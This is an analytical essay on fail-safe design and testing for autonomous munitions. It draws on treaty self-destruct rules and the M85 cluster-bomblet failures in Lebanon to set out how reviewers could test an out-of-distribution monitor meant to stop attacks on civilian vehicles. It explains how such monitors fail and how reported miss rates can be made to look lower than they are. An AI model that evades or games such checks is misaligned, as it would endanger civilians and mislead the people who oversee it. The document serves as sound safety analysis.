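When an operator supervises one munition, the operator's judgement has a large effect on the outcome. When an operator supervises nine, the munitions' default action determines most outcomes, and if the link is jammed, it determines all of them. A commander could truthfully say that each of these situations has a human in the loop.

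The car regulation requires every vehicle to bring itself to a stop whenever the driver does not respond. The American stop-or-ask clause, where it applies, has a similar result. A missing answer is not operator input, so the munition may wait for as long as it can stay in the air, but it may not attack.

Commanders will have reasons to want a munition to attack by default when it loses its link to the operator. If it always aborts, an enemy can use a jammer to protect any tanks that the monitor flags as unfamiliar. Attacking by default removes that advantage, but it makes the safety of the harvester's driver depend on a radio signal that the enemy can jam. When a ship's gun has 5 seconds to stop a missile, an operator has no time to review a referral, so the commander has to decide before the attack whether the gun should fire at unfamiliar tracks.

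Aborting by default is the safer rule for a munition over farmland, though aborting has its own dangers. Regulation No. 157 requires a car to record every transition demand and minimum risk manoeuvre, with the reason and the time. If a munition kept a similar record and transmitted it or returned with it, its owners could count how many requests to a person went unanswered and find out how often a person had made the decision.

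## Self-destruct devices in mines and cluster munitions

If no operator answers and the munition over the harvester aborts, its owners rely on an automatic device to make it safe. Weapons law has made such devices a condition of use since 1907. The self-destruct fuze of the M85, an artillery bomblet, worked well in tests but much less well in war. Its record suggests what proof a state should demand before relying on an OOD monitor.

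### Treaties that require safety devices

Naval contact mines explode when a ship touches them. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they "have missed their mark". A simple mechanism can disarm the weapon when a clock runs out, a mooring cable goes slack or a torpedo reaches the end of its run.

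The Hague convention sets no maximum failure rate and lets states without suitable mines convert theirs "as soon as possible". It applies only if every state in the war is a party. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on its history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it influenced customary law on sea mines.

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets numerical failure limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Designers must ensure that "no more than 10% of activated mines" fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both features, no more than "one in one thousand activated mines" may still work as a mine after 120 days.

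If the two features fail independently, the back-up can fail in up to 1% of mines without exceeding the limit, because 10% of 1% is one in a thousand. Two moderately reliable devices can therefore meet a limit that would be hard to meet with one. Independence is plausible here because a battery runs down whether or not the self-destruct mechanism has worked.

The protocol does not prescribe a test method, a sample size or a level of confidence. States could also defer the requirement for existing mines by up to nine years. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such devices only "to the extent feasible" and gives no figures. The ICRC, which regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, notes that most states soon judged these restrictions insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned these mines in 1997.

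The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans most weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition only if it meets all five conditions in the table. The right-hand column describes a shell filled with M85 bomblets.

| Condition for exemption | M85 shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | 0.292 kg |
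| Each is designed to detect and engage "a single target object" | Explodes on whatever it hits |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Has a burning delay instead |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

None of the conditions sets a failure rate. A reviewer can check the number and weight of the submunitions with a parts list and a scale. The single-target-object condition is the only one in these three treaties that concerns recognising a target. It does not require the submunition to choose the right target, so one that engages a harvester could still meet it.

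### The M85 in Lebanon

An M85 should explode when it hits the ground. If it does not, a burning delay should set it off 15 seconds after it arms in the air, which is usually 5 to 7 seconds after impact. Many states that held the M85 put its failure rate below 1%. When British forces fired about 100,000 of them in southern Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a rate of 0.74%. The M85's Israeli manufacturer quoted 0.06% for "hazardous duds".

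King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared these claims with what they found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the bomblet in the 2006 war. King is a former bomb disposal officer, Dullum was a Norwegian defence scientist, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears mines.

To calculate a failure rate, they needed the number of bomblets as well as the number of duds, and Israel had not released its firing records. But each shell carried 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing, a base part and often a crater. They used these traces to work out how many shells had opened over a site. A clearance team then searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil, recording and photographing every dud. The count also included duds that Lebanese soldiers had already removed, if their positions could be established.

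They examined six sites in detail. At three, the evidence was good enough to calculate a rate:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

At a failure rate of 1%, these eight shells would have left about four duds instead of 42. The table also leaves out three shells at the last site that opened too low or not at all. With their 43 duds included, the failure rate there would be 25%.

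### Why the tests looked so much better

In 2006 Norway fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85 bomblets onto flat, hard gravel, and 104 bomblets (1.11%) failed. Hard ground suits the impact fuze, so the self-destruct mechanism came into play only 35 times. It worked in 26 of those cases, or 74%. Without it, the overall failure rate would have risen only to 1.38%. The test therefore provided much more evidence about the impact fuze than about the self-destruct mechanism, whose true reliability, given so few cases, could have been anywhere from roughly 57% to 87%.

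The same thing could happen in tests of an OOD monitor. If a munition inspects 1,000 vehicles on a test range and only ten are unfamiliar, the monitor could miss all ten and the manufacturer could still report that the weapon behaved correctly 99% of the time.

The M85's self-destruct mechanism also depended on the parts it was meant to back up. It could work only if the bomblet had fully armed, and it used the same detonator as the impact fuze. Of the 104 Norwegian duds, 95 had never armed, so the mechanism could not have destroyed them. An OOD detector that uses features from the munition's own classifier has a similar weakness, because feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs produce nearly the same features as familiar ones, can make both fail at once.

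The manufacturer's 0.06% figure was so low partly because it left out duds that had not armed. When Norwegian scientists put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, 18 exploded, although the scientists had expected tests to confirm that such duds were stable. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from normally opened shells were armed, so even by the manufacturer's definition the failure rate was around 5%. The developer of a monitor could likewise lower the monitor's reported miss rate by leaving out small, distant or partly hidden objects. A reviewer should therefore set the definition of a miss before the test.

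### Objections to the count

The Lebanese sites were not a random sample. Clearance teams reported only places with duds, so the data omit any shell whose bomblets all exploded, as King and colleagues acknowledge. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the result. If each bomblet had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds. Bomblets in the same shell have the same spin and storage history, so such shells would be somewhat more common than that, but the gap between the expected rate and what the teams found is still very large.

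Another possible objection is that the teams confused the M85 with an older version, which Human Rights Watch notes Israel made without a self-destruct device. King and colleagues used photographs to tell the fuzes apart and excluded sites with the older type.

The bomblets in Lebanon were made in 1990, so they were several years older than those in the Norwegian test, and burning delays deteriorate with age. King and colleagues doubt that this mattered much for well-kept ammunition. Switzerland and others claimed to have improved their own versions, but King and colleagues reply that minor changes would not affect most causes of failure. The Norwegian government, which had launched the talks on a cluster munitions treaty, paid for the study, which is a reason to check its method, published in detail. Inter Press Service reported that independent studies under real conditions had found a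 failure rate of 5 to 10%, lower than at the three sites but still far above 1%.

The evidence does not show how much the self-destruct device helped, because M85s failed much less often than older American bomblets but were also better made. Three sites also cannot establish an average failure rate for the whole war, and King and colleagues do not offer one.

### The study's part in the treaty talks

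When the study appeared, more than 90 states were negotiating what became the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Britain had proposed to exempt submunitions with a fail-safe mechanism, and other proposals would have allowed failure rates below 1%. In parallel talks, Germany proposed a 1% limit that counted only "dangerous" duds. King and colleagues objected that nobody could verify such a limit, because tests did not predict how submunitions would perform in war.

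The final treaty contains no failure rate, and a self-destruct device alone does not exempt a weapon. Norwegian People's Aid states that the study informed the negotiations, but it campaigned for the ban and is not a neutral judge of its own influence. According to Borrie's *Unacceptable Harm* (2009), a history of the talks, France withdrew its self-destructing bomblet from service in connection with signing the treaty.

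The treaty's limit on the number of submunitions reduces the harm from failures even when no one knows the failure rate. If 10% fail, an M85 shell leaves about five duds, while a munition with nine submunitions leaves about one. Similarly, capping the number of attacks an autonomous weapon may make limits the damage from a bad monitor.

The argument over failure rates continues. In its *Notice of Re-release* for the study, Norwegian People's Aid cites Lithuania's 2024 notice of withdrawal from the convention and rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat.

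### Three thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a device fails with probability *p*, independently in each trial. The chance that it survives *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a device with failure rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

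For one in a thousand, the answer is 2,995 trials. A handy approximation is 3 divided by *p*. If failures occur, the testers need more trials, as King and colleagues calculated:

| Limit to be shown | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.06% | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 |

Claims of higher reliability quickly become impractical to test. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, the Pentagon put the reliability of its self-destructing mines at 99.99%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 mines without a single failure. King and colleagues consider live-fire tests of advanced submunitions that find their own targets prohibitively expensive at a statistically useful scale.

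The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. Norway's 104 failures support 95% confidence that the failure rate on that range was below about 1.3%, but the rates in Lebanon were around eight times as high. The confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for differences in conditions, such as those between a gravel range and an olive grove.

For an OOD monitor, testers must also decide what counts as one trial. Suppose they film 30 harvesters and take 100 images of each. Images of the same machine tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, a standard formula for grouped samples gives the equivalent number of independent images:

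$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3000}{1 + (100-1)\times 0.5} \approx 59$$

Even if the monitor flagged all 3,000 images, the testers could conclude only that its miss rate on harvesters was below about 5%. To show that the rate was below one in a thousand, they would need about 1,500 different harvesters, again with 100 images of each and no misses.

### A timer and an open class

A self-destruct timer has to respond to one known event, the end of a set period. Engineers can list what might interfere with it, such as cold, shock, damp and age, and test thousands of timers under those conditions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor has to respond to anything missing from the training data. Nobody can draw a random sample of such inputs, because nobody has a list of them.

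The overall miss rate depends on which unfamiliar objects turn up. If kind *k* makes up a share *w*ₖ of the unfamiliar objects in an area and the monitor misses a share *m*ₖ of that kind, the overall rate is

$$m = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

Tests can estimate *m*ₖ only for the kinds they include, and the shares *w*ₖ change with place and season. Suppose the monitor is tested on harvesters, tractors and buses and misses 0.1% of them, but 5% of the unfamiliar objects in a valley are of other kinds. The overall miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.1%, if the monitor catches all the untested kinds, to 5.1%, if it misses them all. Testing it on more images of harvesters would not narrow that range. Even if the monitor never missed a tested kind, the tests could guarantee a miss rate below one in a thousand only if untested kinds made up less than 0.1% of the unfamiliar objects.

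Testing is still useful because many unfamiliar objects are foreseeable, and testers can sample those and limit their claim to them. The ICRC similarly says that a reviewer under Article 36 must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use. Anyone planning to use a munition over farmland, for example, can expect farm machines. A suitably limited claim might be: "For combine harvesters, filmed by this camera in dry daylight from 200 to 500 metres, the miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, at a false alarm rate of 10%."

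Testers can still sample a foreseeable condition badly. In 1999 Norway planted spruce trees on its test range to test whether vegetation affected bomblets. No bomblets caught in the branches, and the testers concluded that vegetation had no effect on the failure rate. But in Lebanon many bomblets caught in olive trees, which the spruces did not represent. Similarly, a test on one manufacturer's green harvesters might poorly predict results for older red ones with the header removed.

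### What a weapons reviewer could ask for

A reviewer could start by asking for separate results for each kind of object, with the number of different machines tested, at the threshold the munition will use in service. An average could hide the fact that a monitor catches every bus but misses most harvesters. The reviewer should also choose some of the test objects and keep them from the developers, who might otherwise tune the monitor to them. Public radar data would not be enough, since the held-out experiments included no tractors, buses or ambulances.

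The required miss rate can be higher than one in a thousand. Almost none of the best detectors in the photograph benchmarks would meet that standard, since they missed between 1% and 65% of unfamiliar images, depending on the collection. Showing that a miss rate is below 10% takes 29 independent encounters without a miss, and showing that it is below 5% takes 59. Whether 10% is low enough depends on what else protects civilians, such as an operator or a restricted area.

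The most relevant figure is how often the monitor misses an object that the model has labelled as a target. Suppose the model labels 50 of 100 harvesters as carriers, and the monitor misses 40 of the 100. If the two mistakes are independent, the munition attacks about 20 harvesters. If the monitor tends to miss the harvesters that look most like carriers, the munition could attack as many as 40. The reviewer therefore needs tests that run both components together on the same objects and include the steps after an alarm, until the abort is complete or an operator answers.

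Approval would also have to lapse when the software changes. The ICRC holds that states must review a weapon again if a modification, including one made through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets. Retraining the model on new images changes its features, so earlier tests of a monitor that relies on those features would no longer be valid.

Records from actual use could then correct the test results, but only if someone plans to collect them. After the 1991 Gulf War, a contractor clearing part of Kuwait reported finding 746 duds of one type of American anti-tank mine. The Department of Defense objected that its forces had fired only 432 mines of that type. GAO replied that the department had offered no data to challenge the main finding that the contractor had found a very large number of duds. Many of the military's records were missing or incomplete, so nobody could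 determine the actual failure rate.

Unfamiliar objects that the monitor fails to flag would be harder to count than duds, which remain on the ground for clearance teams to find. If the munition mistakes a harvester for an armoured carrier and the monitor raises no alarm, the log records an attack on an armoured carrier. Someone has to examine the video or the wreck to find the mistake. As a condition of approval, a reviewer could require that the munition transmit its final images and that someone check a random sample of them.

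Amended Protocol II offers a precedent for handling objects that nobody has tested. It allows a state to use hand-laid anti-personnel mines without the self-destruct and self-deactivation features it otherwise requires, but only inside a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out. A reviewer could impose a similar condition on the munition, allowing it over farmland only where the monitor has passed tests on the local machines, and elsewhere only where soldiers can keep civilians and their vehicles out.
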